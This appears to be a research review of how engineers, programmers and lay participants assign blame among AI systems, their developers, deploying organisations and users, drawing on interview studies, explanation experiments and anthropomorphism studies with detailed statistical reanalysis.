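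Engineers who build AI systems would be a better group than physicians for separating the effects of expertise and self-interest. When physicians blame the maker more than the public does, either could be the reason. Engineers' knowledge is commonly said to make them blame the maker more, but self-interest should make them blame it less. Self-interest therefore could not explain a finding that engineers blame makers more than the public does. If they blamed makers less, they might be protecting themselves or might know that the error was hard to prevent. Asking them about systems from their own industry and from an unrelated one would help distinguish these two explanations.

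Such a study would also need about 310 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the one over vendors in 2021 (43.8% against 32.9%). That is more than twice as many clinicians as LaRocco and colleagues surveyed. Interviews with AI developers involve far fewer people, but unlike percentages, they can show what engineers believe they could have prevented.

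## How people who build AI divide responsibility for it

In interviews, people who build AI systems usually accept some responsibility for them and assign the rest to employers, clients, lawmakers, other engineers and users. This does not fit the common claim that people who understand AI hold its makers responsible. But the interviewees are makers themselves and, like the physicians, have an interest in who is held responsible.

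### The problem of many hands

Responsibility for AI is hard to assign partly because of what philosophers call the problem of many hands. Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*, an article about the ethics researcher Tricia Griffin, defines this as the difficulty of placing blame when several people contribute to an outcome. Hundreds of developers may contribute parts to one AI product.

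In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) describe how a power plant might get a camera system that detects people at its perimeter. Academics publish a method, open-source programmers turn it into a model that anyone can download, and a contractor trains the model further to work with the plant's cameras.

Suppose the finished system fails to notice a trespasser at night, who is then electrocuted. The academics had never heard of the plant. The open-source programmers knew that few of their training images showed people in the dark, but didn't know that anyone would use the model to guard a power plant. The contractor knew about the plant but had never seen the images. In the Path Model, blame depends partly on foresight, and the knowledge needed to foresee this death was divided among the three groups. The contractor could still have tested the system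 at night, so blame can be hard to place when many people contribute, but not impossible.

### Twenty-one practitioners in Australia

Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, interviewed 21 people who develop AI in Australia. Seven worked mainly in universities, seven in the public sector and seven in private companies. Their projects included government chatbots, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. Orr and Davis asked them about their work, how they made decisions, how fairness and ethics came into design, and what ethical problems the field faced. They did not define ethics, so that they could learn what the practitioners meant by it.

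The practitioners thought more powerful parties set the goals. Several began with the law, and one from the public sector said that an organisation using data first asks whether something is legal, and that whether it is ethical is "nice to think about". Others relied on their employer's values, including one who praised their company's ethics but could not remember what its motto stood for. A private-sector practitioner said that clients "are in charge". Another described data scientists whose employers told them to maximise profit or clicks and gave them no moral guidance.

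But the practitioners saw themselves as doing more than following orders, since they made technical choices that nobody above them understood well enough to check. One academic said there is always someone "telling you what to do, not how to do it". A private-sector practitioner said that accountability never came up with clients, because clients did not know enough to raise it. One from the public sector admitted that developers often make trade-offs without understanding what these mean for other people.

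The practitioners also assigned responsibility to users once a system was in use, and one compared AI developers to people who make guns for the army. Orr and Davis conclude that practitioners assigned some responsibility to the machines too, because the machines keep changing in ways their designers cannot foresee. This is close to Matthias's argument about machines that learn.

The interviews give only weak support for the conclusion about machines. One academic imagined having to defend a medical system after a fault killed someone, and said the developers had missed the fault because the system was so complicated, not because they were negligent. That is a reason to excuse the developers but not to blame the machine, and the same academic said there was not really any such thing as an autonomous agent. The quotations mostly express doubt that the maker could have foreseen a fault, which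 is different from thinking the machine is at fault.

Some of the responsibility that practitioners assigned to clients stayed with the makers. Orr and Davis use "client" for anyone who commissions and oversees AI work without doing the technical part, including senior executives at a practitioner's own organisation. To someone harmed by the product, those executives are part of the company that made it. An engineer who says management chose the goal may therefore be shifting responsibility only within that company.

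Orr and Davis did not count how many practitioners named each party as responsible or ask anyone to estimate shares, so we can't tell how much responsibility the practitioners accepted. The 21 practitioners had also agreed to talk about ethics, and people who refused might have accepted less.

### Passing responsibility along the supply chain

Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers about how far they thought they could address possible harms and were responsible for doing so. The engineers, all but one of them men, were in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa, and came from eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects. They readily acknowledged harms, but almost always thought that addressing them was somebody else's job, usually outside their own team.

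Widder and Nafus trace this largely to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts so that people working on one part can ignore the details of the others. Modularity makes large programs manageable, but it also gives engineers an accepted technical reason not to ask what happens outside their part.

The engineers' reasons depended on where they worked in the supply chain. One who made general-purpose tools compared himself to someone who makes equipment for making pipe, which a customer turns into gun barrels. Another, who had built a machine translation demo from existing components, did not consider it his job to correct biased translations. He thought that any engineer who built on his work would know about bias, and that the client who deployed the service was ultimately responsible. A technical lead who worked closer to the users, at a company making virtual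 reality software for the defence industry, was glad that programme managers dealt with customers because this let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

Some teams acted on the problem instead of passing it on. An engineer whose team was asked to track garment workers watched the client's videos and saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night. She realised that the system would report them for taking a break. Her team kept giving the project low priority until the client withdrew. Another team removed parts of its software that would have made it easy to turn face detection (is this a face?) into facial recognition (whose face is this?). Both teams had the same kind of technical knowledge as their colleagues elsewhere, but they had looked at what their work would do to particular people and found something they could do about it.

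Someone can know exactly how a model works and very little about who will use it. Knowledge of the users seems to have affected these engineers' sense of responsibility more than technical knowledge did. The interviews cannot confirm this, because engineers who already felt responsible may have been more likely to find out who the users would be.

### What developers have the power to stop

Griffin's doctoral research came closer to measuring what developers can do. In 2022, she interviewed 40 developers around the world about the ethics of their occupation. She asked 37 of them whether they could pause a project or withdraw part of a working system to investigate a possible harm. Seventeen said they could, 13 said they could only take the matter to a manager, and seven said they could not. So 30 of the 37 (81%) could at least raise a concern.

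Griffin also asked whether developers in their position should have this power. Of the 35 who answered, 16 thought they should be able to act directly, 18 thought they should only be able to refer the matter to someone more senior, and one said no. Developers thought senior people and those who had built the model had more authority to step in, and that everyone had less once a system was in use.

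Many of the developers saw algorithms as neutral tools and thought the ethical questions lay in how people used them. Yet they also described choosing which data to keep, what a model should optimise, and how much fairness to give up for safety. Griffin and her colleagues concluded that developers often make ethical decisions without realising it. If so, developers will underestimate their own responsibility even when they try to be honest about it.

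*Tech workers' perspectives on ethical issues in AI development* (Browne, Drage and McInerney, 2024) examines which ethical issues workers at one major AI company considered most pressing, using data collected in 2020 and 2021. The workers found the word "bias" confusing and did not necessarily see a connection between the company's diversity programmes and its AI development. They were especially worried about monitoring and maintaining unwieldy old systems. The study did not cover whom they would blame for a harm, but old systems create another version of the many-hands problem, because the people who made the original choices may have left the company.

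### An accurate description or an excuse

Engineers who say that others are mostly responsible may be describing their workplaces accurately, but they may also be excusing themselves. It is hard to tell the difference in an interview.

There is good evidence that many engineers have limited power. One of Widder and Nafus's participants learned from an announcement that executives had cancelled two of his team's large contracts over ethical concerns. He agreed with the decision but had played no part in it. Sum, Konvicka and colleagues (2025) found that tech workers have less power than the industry's reputation for privilege suggests, because their working conditions are fragmented and unstable. In a 2019 survey by Doteveryone, a British think tank, 63% of tech workers wanted more opportunity to think about the impact of their products and 45% thought their sector had too little regulation.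 People who only wanted an excuse would have little reason to ask for more opportunity to think about impact, though they might still welcome regulation because a law can spare them an awkward decision.

The translation engineer sounded to Widder and Nafus as if he was stating facts, not trying to excuse himself. He had begun the interview by apologising that his project was too simple to be much use to research on ethics. But they noticed that participants often used the passive voice for decisions they could have made differently, as when this engineer said that "the data input was taken from official available sources".

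A stronger reason for suspicion is that engineers at every point in the chain placed responsibility elsewhere. Even if none of them controlled the outcome alone, they could not all be right that the next person would deal with it, because the chain ends somewhere. Widder and Nafus found that even people close to the end users passed responsibility on. Griffin's figures also count against a general claim that engineers are powerless, although being allowed to tell a manager achieves little if the manager does nothing.

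*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) tries to estimate from incidents how often developers might be responsible. The researchers asked 153 workers which traits they wanted AI to have in various tasks and 193 developers which traits they would design. They considered developers potentially responsible for deliberately designing a trait that workers did not want, such as imagination in a system for drafting reports. By this rule, developers may have been responsible in 293 of 378 cases (78%) in which a task involved a misaligned AI.

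That figure weakens the claim that harms mostly come from users or unpredictable machines, but it does not show that developers were to blame in 78% of cases. A developer can choose an unpopular trait for a good reason. The preferences also describe kinds of task, so they cannot be used to tell who chose the design of the system involved in a particular incident, or whether an engineer who objected could have changed it.

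The description of AI development as work divided among many people is more convincing from an individual engineer than from a company. An engineer may truthfully say that she saw only one component and had no say in the product's purpose, but her employer decided how to divide the work and could have paid somebody to examine the whole. Griffin reaches a similar view in *AI's moral architects*. She would leave legal responsibility with the companies that deploy AI or their chief executives, but expects developers to account for their own choices. She also warns that developers who contribute only a small piece have "plausible deniability".

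Companies do not always accept the responsibility that their engineers assign to them. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of responses to real AI harms, found that large technology companies engaged with their accountability when a regulator had authority over the harm and put pressure on them. Without regulation, they engaged superficially or not at all. If engineers assign responsibility to executives, and executives acknowledge it only when forced to, a victim can be left with nobody who accepts responsibility, even if each engineer describes their own role accurately.

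### Programmers and their coding assistants

Since these interviews, many programmers have started to delegate much of their work to AI. This makes them both users of an AI system and makers of the software it helps write, and researchers have begun to study how responsible they feel for that software.

In *Whose Code Is It?*, Seo, Deldari and Mentis (2026) ran an experiment in which each developer used a coding assistant at three levels of autonomy. The assistant gave minimal help at the low level, made substantial suggestions at the medium level, and wrote the complete code at the high level. The study had 30 participants, according to *It Is Not My Code Anymore* (Camargo, 2026), a research note on responsibility for AI-written software. The table shows how the participants' answers changed.

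| | Low autonomy | Medium autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling that they possessed the code | Highest | Lower | Lowest |
| Identifying with the code | High | About the same as low | Much lower |
| Feeling responsible for the code | Highest | Lower | Lower, but still present |
| Whom they saw as the owner and responsible party | Mostly the human | Uncertain | Mostly the AI |
| Willingness to be accountable for code in a live product | Stable | Stable | Stable |

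Developers felt less responsible when the assistant did more, and at the high level of assistance they attributed responsibility mainly to the AI. This is the clearest evidence so far that people with technical skills will assign responsibility to a machine in their own field. Yet they remained just as willing to be accountable for the code once it was in a live product. Feeling responsible for code and agreeing to answer for it are evidently separate, so a study that measured only one would mislead readers about the other.

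With 30 participants, a comparison between two autonomy levels would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about half a standard deviation, so Seo and colleagues could have missed a smaller decline in accountability. Because they varied the assistant's autonomy and not the participants' knowledge, their results also cannot show whether expert programmers assign the AI more or less responsibility than beginners do.

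Programming students show a similar loss of ownership. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students who used ChatGPT considered an average of 44.6% of their submitted code their own, compared with 80.8% among 26 students who could use Google but not AI. Eleven of the 29 would have named ChatGPT as co-author or main author. The study measured ownership and authorship, not responsibility, so it doesn't show that these students would blame ChatGPT for a bug.

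Working programmers still treat accountability as belonging to people. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) analysed writing by four prominent programmers who in 2025 were early adopters of coding agents (AI systems that can carry out programming tasks by themselves). The researchers then surveyed other developers in 2026. The four programmers let agents draft specifications and suggest alternatives but kept decisions about the overall design for themselves. By 2026, agents were doing much more of the work, but accountability still lay with people. Ververs and colleagues describe their research as exploratory and do not claim that the survey represents developers in general.

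Some of this stability may come from rules rather than personal conviction. webpack, a popular open-source tool for building websites, has an *AI Usage Policy* that makes human contributors "fully accountable" for AI-written code and requires them to read all of it before asking anyone else to review it. A programmer used to such rules might accept accountability for a mistake as a condition of the job while privately thinking the AI made it. The policy also covers only the contributor's responsibility to the project, not what the company that made the AI assistant owes to either.

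### From general responsibility to a particular harm

When researchers ask AI experts who should deal with AI's risks, the answers are closer to the common claim. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 international experts about 24 risks in late 2025. The experts answered anonymously over three rounds and could revise their ratings after seeing one another's reasons. They assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users among the most vulnerable groups.

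This does not contradict the interviews. Saeri and colleagues asked who was responsible for addressing risks, which is a question about the future. They define responsibility by who can address a risk, who should, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. These criteria resemble capacity and obligation in the Path Model, but blame also depends on what somebody did. A company can be mainly responsible for preventing a type of accident but deserve no blame for one that happens despite every reasonable precaution. The panel was also broader than the groups of engineers interviewed, and many of its members would not have been judging their own work.

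For similar reasons, researchers cannot compare the interviews directly with ratings of a particular harm. Orr and Davis's practitioners were explaining how their jobs worked, and each had a different system in mind. The time they spent discussing clients or engineers does not measure how much responsibility they assigned to each. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), by contrast, mock jurors all read the same descriptions of harm and divided fault among the parties. They also answered the Path Model's questions about cause, intention, obligation and capacity. A practitioner who thinks clients are generally responsible for AI could still blame an engineer for nearly all of a particular harm after reading that the engineer had ignored a failed test.

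Camargo's research note contains a case that would test this. A language model writes code that divides by zero, a developer approves it without reading closely, the program crashes, and a student cannot enrol at a university. Camargo distinguishes who produced the faulty line (the model) from who should have caught it and who must now get the student enrolled. He also asks whether people would attribute the code the same way after a failure as after a success. Seo and colleagues' experiment did not test that, because they measured how developers felt about code they had produced with an assistant, not whom they blamed after it had harmed someone.

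## Whether explaining the technology changes who is blamed

Experimenters can test whether knowledge changes blame by giving information about a system to some participants, chosen at random. If those participants then assign blame clearly differently from the rest, the difference probably comes from what they learned. Comparing experts with other people, or well-informed participants with less informed ones, cannot show that knowledge is the cause, because those groups also differ in other ways.

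What people learn about the technology also matters. Suppose a company sells an app that identifies mushrooms from photographs. The company could explain one output by marking the part of a photo that led the app to classify a mushroom as edible. It could explain how the app works by saying that the software learned to match visual patterns in labelled photographs and cannot smell a mushroom or cut one open. Or it could explain who controls the app, meaning who chose the photographs, who decided how many errors to accept and who could have withdrawn it from sale. An engineer who had built the app might know all of this, but researchers studying blame have mostly explained single outputs, which teaches people much less.

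### Mushrooms and a poisoned friend

*Moral reasoning in a digital age*, by Mara, Leichtmann and colleagues, reports two experiments with such an app, called Forestly. In the first, 410 people saw 15 photographs of mushrooms with the app's classifications and decided which mushrooms to pick. For about half the participants, the app also highlighted the regions of each photo that most affected its classification and showed example photos for comparison. Participants then imagined that they had trusted the app and given a friend a mushroom that turned out to be poisonous. They rated how much they blamed the AI and themselves on separate scales from 1 to 7.

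Participants who had seen explanations blamed the AI less on average (3.72 against 4.15), a small effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation (p = 0.012). They blamed themselves slightly more (5.53 against 5.34), but that difference was not statistically significant. Nobody rated the developer, so the experiment cannot show whether any blame shifted from the AI to its maker.

Mara and colleagues consider two reasons why explanations might matter. People may blame an app because they think it has a mind and could have prevented the harm, and an explanation could change that impression. People may also use an app as a scapegoat to protect themselves from guilt. This is harder if the app highlighted a patch of grass instead of the mushroom, because the user could have noticed that something was wrong. But people who give up a scapegoat should blame themselves more, and these participants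 did not clearly do so.

The second experiment had 501 participants and tested three types of explanation separately. The friend in the story was now a mushroom enthusiast, who might have been expected to check the gift. Participants rated the developers and the friend as well as the AI and themselves.

| What participants saw | Blame for the AI | Blame for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| The classification only | 4.72 | 4.61 |
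| Highlighted regions | 4.53 | 4.71 |
| Similar photographs | 4.62 | 4.95 |
| Highlighted regions with labels for what the app had detected | 4.60 | 4.74 |

None of the explanations significantly changed how much people blamed the AI. Showing similar photographs came closest to changing how much people blamed themselves, but the effect was no longer significant after correcting for the three comparisons with the control group (p = 0.15).

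This is only weak evidence against the first result, because with about 125 people in each group, a comparison between two groups had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the first experiment. All three groups given explanations also blamed the AI a little less than the control group did. If the four groups were equal in size, the published figures imply an average reduction of 0.14 points, which does not differ significantly from the first experiment's 0.43. Averaging the two experiments, with more weight on the more precise estimate, gives a reduction of about 0.27 points (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.50). Explanations of single outputs may therefore slightly reduce how much people blame the AI, but this estimate depends heavily on the first experiment.

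### Blame for the developer and the user

In the second experiment, participants blamed themselves (4.74) and the AI (4.63) about equally, the developers less (4.27) and the friend least (3.70). Mara and colleagues did not test whether the explanations changed blame for the developers, the comparison most relevant to the common claim about expertise.

Blame for the AI did correlate strongly with blame for its developers (0.63). It had almost no correlation with self-blame (0.01) and a slightly negative one with blame for the friend (−0.15), so the link was not just the result of some people rating everybody highly. Participants seem to have treated the AI and its developers as belonging together. If so, information that lowers blame for the AI might also lower blame for its developers.

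Mara and colleagues conclude that participants blamed each party according to how far they thought it was obliged and able to prevent the poisoning, as the Path Model predicts. Their best evidence is what participants wrote. One blamed the developers because they "must check their app", while another blamed the friend for not checking what he ate. Some considered only causation and blamed everyone who had contributed.

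The ratings support the conclusion less strongly. Participants rated only their own capacity, by judging whether they could have recognised the wrong classification, and this correlated at just 0.17 with self-blame. The closest they came to rating obligation was rating how far they agreed that the AI was responsible for its actions, which is an ambiguous phrase. Those who agreed more blamed both the AI (a correlation of 0.30) and its developers (0.37) more, so holding the AI responsible evidently did not require excusing the developers.

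### An ordinary reason and a sexist one

Lima and colleagues measured blame for the machine, its developer and the organisation using it in all three studies, so their experiments better test whether explanations move blame to the maker. Participants read either no explanation of the AI system's decision, an ordinary reason or a discriminatory one. In the hiring story, the system rejected the applicant because she lacked experience or because she was a woman. In the hospital stories, it classified the patient as non-critical because of a lack of pre-existing conditions, or because of gender or race.

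The table shows the difference in average blame between each group and the group that received no explanation, in points on scales from 0 to 6. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Reason given | AI system | Developer | Firm or hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, study 1 (hiring) | −0.57 | +0.27 | −0.02 |
| Ordinary, study 2 (hospital) | −0.58 | −0.31 | −0.20 |
| Ordinary, study 3 (hospital) | +0.14 | +0.14 | +0.04 |
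| Discriminatory, study 1 | −0.07 | +1.74* | +1.16* |
| Discriminatory, study 2 | +0.10 | +0.70* | +0.32 |
| Discriminatory, study 3 | +0.13 | +1.00* | +0.28 |

When systems gave ordinary reasons for their decisions, participants did not blame anyone significantly more or less. Participants did notice the reasons, because they rated these systems 1.5 to 2.1 points higher on how much the systems had explained their decisions. The scales could also detect differences in blame, since participants in the two hospital studies blamed the hospital about 0.8 points more when the patient died than when she eventually received medication.

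Learning of the discriminatory reasons made participants blame the developer more in every study but barely changed how much they blamed the machine, so blame did not shift from one to the other. Participants did not need to understand AI to see that turning somebody away for being a woman was wrong.

People are rarely told when a real system has discriminated. If a hiring system gives low scores to applicants with gaps in their employment, an engineer might notice sooner than a layperson that this will disadvantage many mothers. Expertise could therefore increase blame for the maker by helping people find a fault. This process differs from realising that the machine is only software, and Lima and colleagues did not test it. They cite research in which people with different AI backgrounds interpreted the same explanations differently. They also warn that developers could choose explanations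 that hide discrimination. Such explanations would presumably work best on people who cannot check them.

### Why the results differ

The estimates from the two sets of studies are close, although Mara and colleagues' first experiment found that explanations reduced blame for the AI and Lima and colleagues found no effect. Across Lima and colleagues' three studies, an ordinary reason reduced blame for the AI system by an average of about 0.24 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval from a reduction of 0.53 to an increase of 0.06). The average reduction in the mushroom experiments, calculated the same way and also on a seven-point scale, was 0.27. A single small effect could account for both sets of results, although the increase in blame in Lima and colleagues' largest study is some evidence against this.

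In Lima and colleagues' studies, the average change in blame for the developer was almost exactly zero, with an interval of about a quarter of a point either way. So even if ordinary explanations slightly reduce blame for the machine, there is no sign that this blame shifts to the developer.

The studies' designs also give some reasons to expect different results. Mara and colleagues' participants had used the app themselves and seen explanations for 15 mushrooms before they imagined the poisoning. They could have used a similar explanation to catch the mistake. Lima and colleagues' participants read one sentence about a decision that affected a stranger. The job applicant received the reason along with her rejection, too late to prevent it. In the Path Model, an explanation can increase somebody's capacity to prevent a harm only if it arrives in time.

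Lima and colleagues also asked participants how responsible each party was for making sure that the decision was correct, which is close to obligation in the model. Participants rated the developer's responsibility at about 4.1 to 4.4 points and the AI system's at only 2.7 to 3.3. In the first two studies, neither the ordinary nor the discriminatory reasons significantly changed these ratings for any party on average, and the effects in the third were small. If people already think that checking the system was the developer's job, a sentence about why the system rejected someone gives them little reason to change their minds.

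Explanations could even lead people to hold an AI system more responsible. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether used cars were worth more than $15,000, with recommendations from an AI system. About half, chosen at random, also saw how much the car's features had influenced each recommendation. The explanations made the system seem more transparent, and people who found it more transparent assigned it more responsibility. Matschak and colleagues argue that seeing how an AI system weighs information makes it look more like a decision-maker.

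Only part of that argument has experimental support. The researchers randomly assigned who received explanations, but not how transparent people found the system, and someone who likes an AI system may rate it highly on everything. The direct correlation between receiving explanations and assigning responsibility to the AI was 0.10, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 200. The task involved no harm, and participants did not rate the maker. The result gives reason to doubt that explanations always reduce the responsibility people assign to a machine, but it is weak evidence that they increase it.

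Explanations may also reduce the blame placed on users. Lima and colleagues cite an early experiment in which people blamed a machine's users less when the machine explained why it had made a mistake. In the mushroom experiments, however, explanations seemed to slightly increase users' self-blame, perhaps because these explanations came before the mistake and could have helped users avoid it.

### Explaining how a system works

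Lima and colleagues' third study included a brief test of whether this kind of knowledge changes blame. Some participants read that the hospital's AI system had learned from past decisions about patients, without explicit rules set by its developers. This feature of learning machines led Matthias to doubt whether their makers can be responsible. Reading about it had no significant effect on how much participants blamed the machine, the developer or the hospital.

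The message also hardly changed how much control participants thought the developer had over the decision, accounting for only about 1% of the variation. Lima and colleagues considered the manipulation unsuccessful and left it out of their main analysis. Two sentences about machine learning were not enough to shift blame, but the study cannot show what would happen if people did come to believe that the developer had little control.

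Even participants who understood the message could have drawn opposite conclusions about whether to blame the developer. That the system had no explicit rules suggests the developer could not predict each decision. But if it learned from past decisions, somebody chose those decisions as examples and could have checked them for bias. An expert would probably think of both points, while a layperson might think of only one.

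A longer lesson had no clear effect on how much mind people saw in AI. In November 2024, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, showed short videos about large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They recruited 470 people in the United States who had no computer science background and described their knowledge of AI as very limited or basic. Participants watched one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or no video:

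- The machine video explained that a language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. The model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability and picks one of the likeliest.
- The tool video described what language models are useful for and how to write better requests.
- The companion video described talking to a language model as "like talking to a close friend who truly cares about you".

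Participants then rated language models on 40 mental capacities, from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable). Those who had watched the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups combined for cognitive capacities such as reasoning and remembering (5.00 against 4.47) and for emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62). The difference remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities the video mentioned. The machine and tool videos did not change participants' ratings compared with no video.

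In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and ten of the capacities. The companion video again raised the ratings. Belief in the five cognitive capacities that both experiments included had fallen slightly, from 5.58 to 5.22, but the videos' effects had not changed significantly.

The machine video is the closest of these experiments to a lesson in how AI works. Its lack of effect matters for the common theory that experts blame machines less because machines no longer seem to have minds once people understand how they work. Ratings of emotional capacities were already near the bottom of the scale, so they had little room to fall. Ratings of cognitive capacities had plenty of room, but learning about next-word prediction did not lower them.

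But the video may have weakened its own message. To explain how a language model uses context, the narrator asked viewers how they would finish the sentence "My favorite summer activity is going to the..." and said that attention in a language model works similarly. Viewers may have concluded that the model reasons somewhat as they do. Experts also use the word "attention", but they know which calculation it refers to.

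Chen and colleagues tested whether a message changes how much mind people see in a machine, but they did not measure blame. In the mushroom data, the link between perceived mind and blame looked weak. Ratings of the AI's free will, intentions, mind and ability to make its own decisions had correlations of only 0.01 to 0.09 with blame for it, compared with 0.33 to 0.43 with whether participants thought it was responsible for its actions. A companion message could therefore raise belief in a machine's mind without noticeably changing blame, although people may react differently to a chatbot than to an app that identifies mushrooms. Experiments on humanlike design test the link between perceived mind and blame more directly by changing the machine itself.

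The machine video did affect behaviour. In the 2025 experiment, participants answered factual questions using responses from a fictitious language model, some of which contradicted themselves. Those who had watched the machine video accepted the contradictory answers 57% of the time, compared with 62% across all participants. If learning how a system works helps users catch its mistakes, people might reasonably blame informed users more for missing them. No one has tested this by combining such a lesson with a harmful error.

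### Explaining who controls a system

Telling people who controls a machine can change how much they blame it. Furlough, Stokes and Gillan described to participants robots that made mistakes while working with people. According to NC State's announcement of the results, participants usually blamed the robot when they learned that it was autonomous and the human was only monitoring it. Lima and colleagues cite this as evidence that people blame autonomous machines more than machines that depend on human input.

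But participants who judged an autonomous robot and those who judged a robot under human control were judging different events, whereas an expert and a layperson may judge the same event with different knowledge of it. To test the effect of knowledge, researchers would have to keep the case the same and tell only some participants who controlled the machine. The robot experiment also concerned a choice between blaming the robot and blaming the person working with it, which left out the maker.

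When Lima and colleagues' participants explained their ratings of the AI system, 443 of the 993 who gave usable answers mentioned its programming or its developers without being prompted. These participants blamed the machine less and its developer more than the others did. Many rejected or limited blame for the machine on the grounds that people had decided how it would behave.

Such views were much more closely related to blame for the machine than anything the experimenters told participants. A statistical model accounted for about 44% of the variation in blame for the AI system when it included participants' explanations of their ratings, and about 3% when it did not. The 44% is somewhat misleading, because participants were explaining the same ratings that the model predicted. Someone who has just given a machine no blame will naturally write that machines cannot be blamed. Still, people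 evidently brought strong views about machines with them, and a one-sentence explanation from the experimenters did little to change those views.

Researchers could test whether teaching people about the maker's control changes whom they blame by giving everyone the hospital story and telling a random third what the developer controlled: which past cases the system learned from, how the developer tested it, and whether the hospital could change its settings. Another third would read an equally long account of how the system learns, and the rest would read neither. Researchers would first check that each message had changed what people believed, then ask how much they blamed the machine, the developer and the hospital, using a separate scale for each. Detecting a quarter-point change in blame for the developer would take about 750 people in each group. The message about control would have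 to avoid suggesting that the developer had done anything wrong, because Lima and colleagues' participants blamed developers more when they learned of discrimination, even though they were taught nothing about how AI works.

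## Whether a humanlike machine draws blame away from its maker

Giving an AI system a name and a friendly manner doesn't change how it works or who controls it, but critics worry that doing so can protect its maker from blame. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) warns that humanlike language can shift perceived agency away from developers and deployers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 concerns about treating AI as human, including that companies could evade blame by pointing to their AI "agent".

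There is fairly good evidence that people blame a machine more when it seems to have a mind. It is much less certain that they then blame its maker less, because the clearest evidence comes from scales that divide a fixed total of blame, so any increase for the machine must reduce the blame given to someone else.

### Dividing responsibility among four parties

In 2020, only seven of the more than 1,300 resident physicians at Stanford Medical Center received priority doses of the COVID-19 vaccine, while some administrators and remote workers were on the priority list. The centre's leaders apologised and attributed the oversight to "very complex algorithms". *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) turned this incident and four others into short stories about AI systems that do wrong. In another story, photo software labels African Americans as gorillas.

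In the first of three studies, 180 people each read three of the stories. They rated the AI's perceived agency (its awareness of its surroundings and its ability to plan and make intentional decisions) and its perceived experience (its emotions and personality). They also divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government.

| | Average share | Correlation with perceived agency | Correlation with perceived experience |
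|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 7.8% | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Programmer | 40.5% | −0.06 | −0.14 |
| Company | 34.8% | −0.19 | −0.23 |
| Government | 16.9% | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Participants who saw more of a mind in the AI assigned more of the responsibility to it and less to the company. Each extra point of perceived mind, on a scale from 1 to 7, was associated with an increase of 3.8 percentage points in the AI's share and a decrease of 3.0 in the company's. Perceived mind did not significantly predict the programmer's share or the government's.

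When Joo analysed the two kinds of perceived mind together, experience predicted the AI's share more strongly than agency did (4.1 points against 1.0). Gray and colleagues' survey would suggest the reverse, since deserving punishment was mainly associated with agency there. But the average rating for experience in Joo's study was only 1.6, so the comparison is mostly between people who saw no feelings in the AI and people who saw slight ones. The link between mind and blame was also weak in the mushroom experiments and among the mock jurors in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, so it may depend on the system or the story.

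### Separating displacement from arithmetic

The table shows how the four shares correlated with one another.

| | Programmer | Company | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | −0.11 | −0.44 | −0.15 |
| Programmer | | −0.46 | −0.62 |
| Company | | | −0.16 |

The six correlations average −0.32, almost exactly the −0.33 that the formula gives when four parties share a fixed total, so together they are no evidence of displacement.

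But the scale did not force participants to take the AI's extra share mainly from the company. The standard deviation was 10.15 points for the AI's share and 14.30 for the company's, so each extra point for the AI went with 0.62 fewer points for the company (−0.44 × 14.30/10.15 = −0.62). Participants who gave the AI ten more points typically gave the company about 6.2 fewer, the government 2.1 fewer and the programmer 1.8 fewer. If each party had lost points in proportion to its average share, the programmer would have lost the most (4.4), followed by the company (3.8) and the government (1.8).

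This uneven loss is the only evidence of displacement that the fixed total does not explain. Joo suggests that programmers are too closely involved in building an AI system to claim that it acted independently, whereas a company's complex structure makes its role harder to identify. But because people were dividing a fixed amount of blame, the pattern does not show that anyone judged the company less harshly.

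### Adding a name and a personality

In two further studies, Joo changed how humanlike the AI seemed. In one, 163 people made 216 judgements about the vaccine story and a story about censored news. Some read about a plain AI program, and others read about an AI called Tay, "a tall 30-year-old male" who enjoys hiking, has a dog and loves Star Wars. Participants rated each party's fault on a separate scale from 1 to 7.

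In the last study, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. About half of them were told that the AI was called Tony, "a fun-loving guy who likes to play guitar", who could make intentional decisions. Participants divided 100% of the responsibility among five parties, including the company's AI management team.

| | Separate scales: plain AI | Separate scales: Tay | Fixed total: plain AI | Fixed total: Tony |
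|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.36 | 3.03 | 5.8% | 10.2% |
| Programmer | 5.78 | 6.13 | 22.5% | 25.4% |
| Company | 5.63 | 6.04 | 29.5% | 23.2% |
| AI management team | | | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| Government | 5.02 | 5.23 | 11.2% | 11.1% |

Both personalities made participants see more of a mind in the AI. On separate scales, participants also blamed Tay significantly more than the plain program and, if anything, blamed the company slightly more. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the company's blame runs from a fall of 0.04 points to a rise of 0.83, so a fall large enough to matter is unlikely. The company's rating started at 5.63, which left plenty of room for it to fall.

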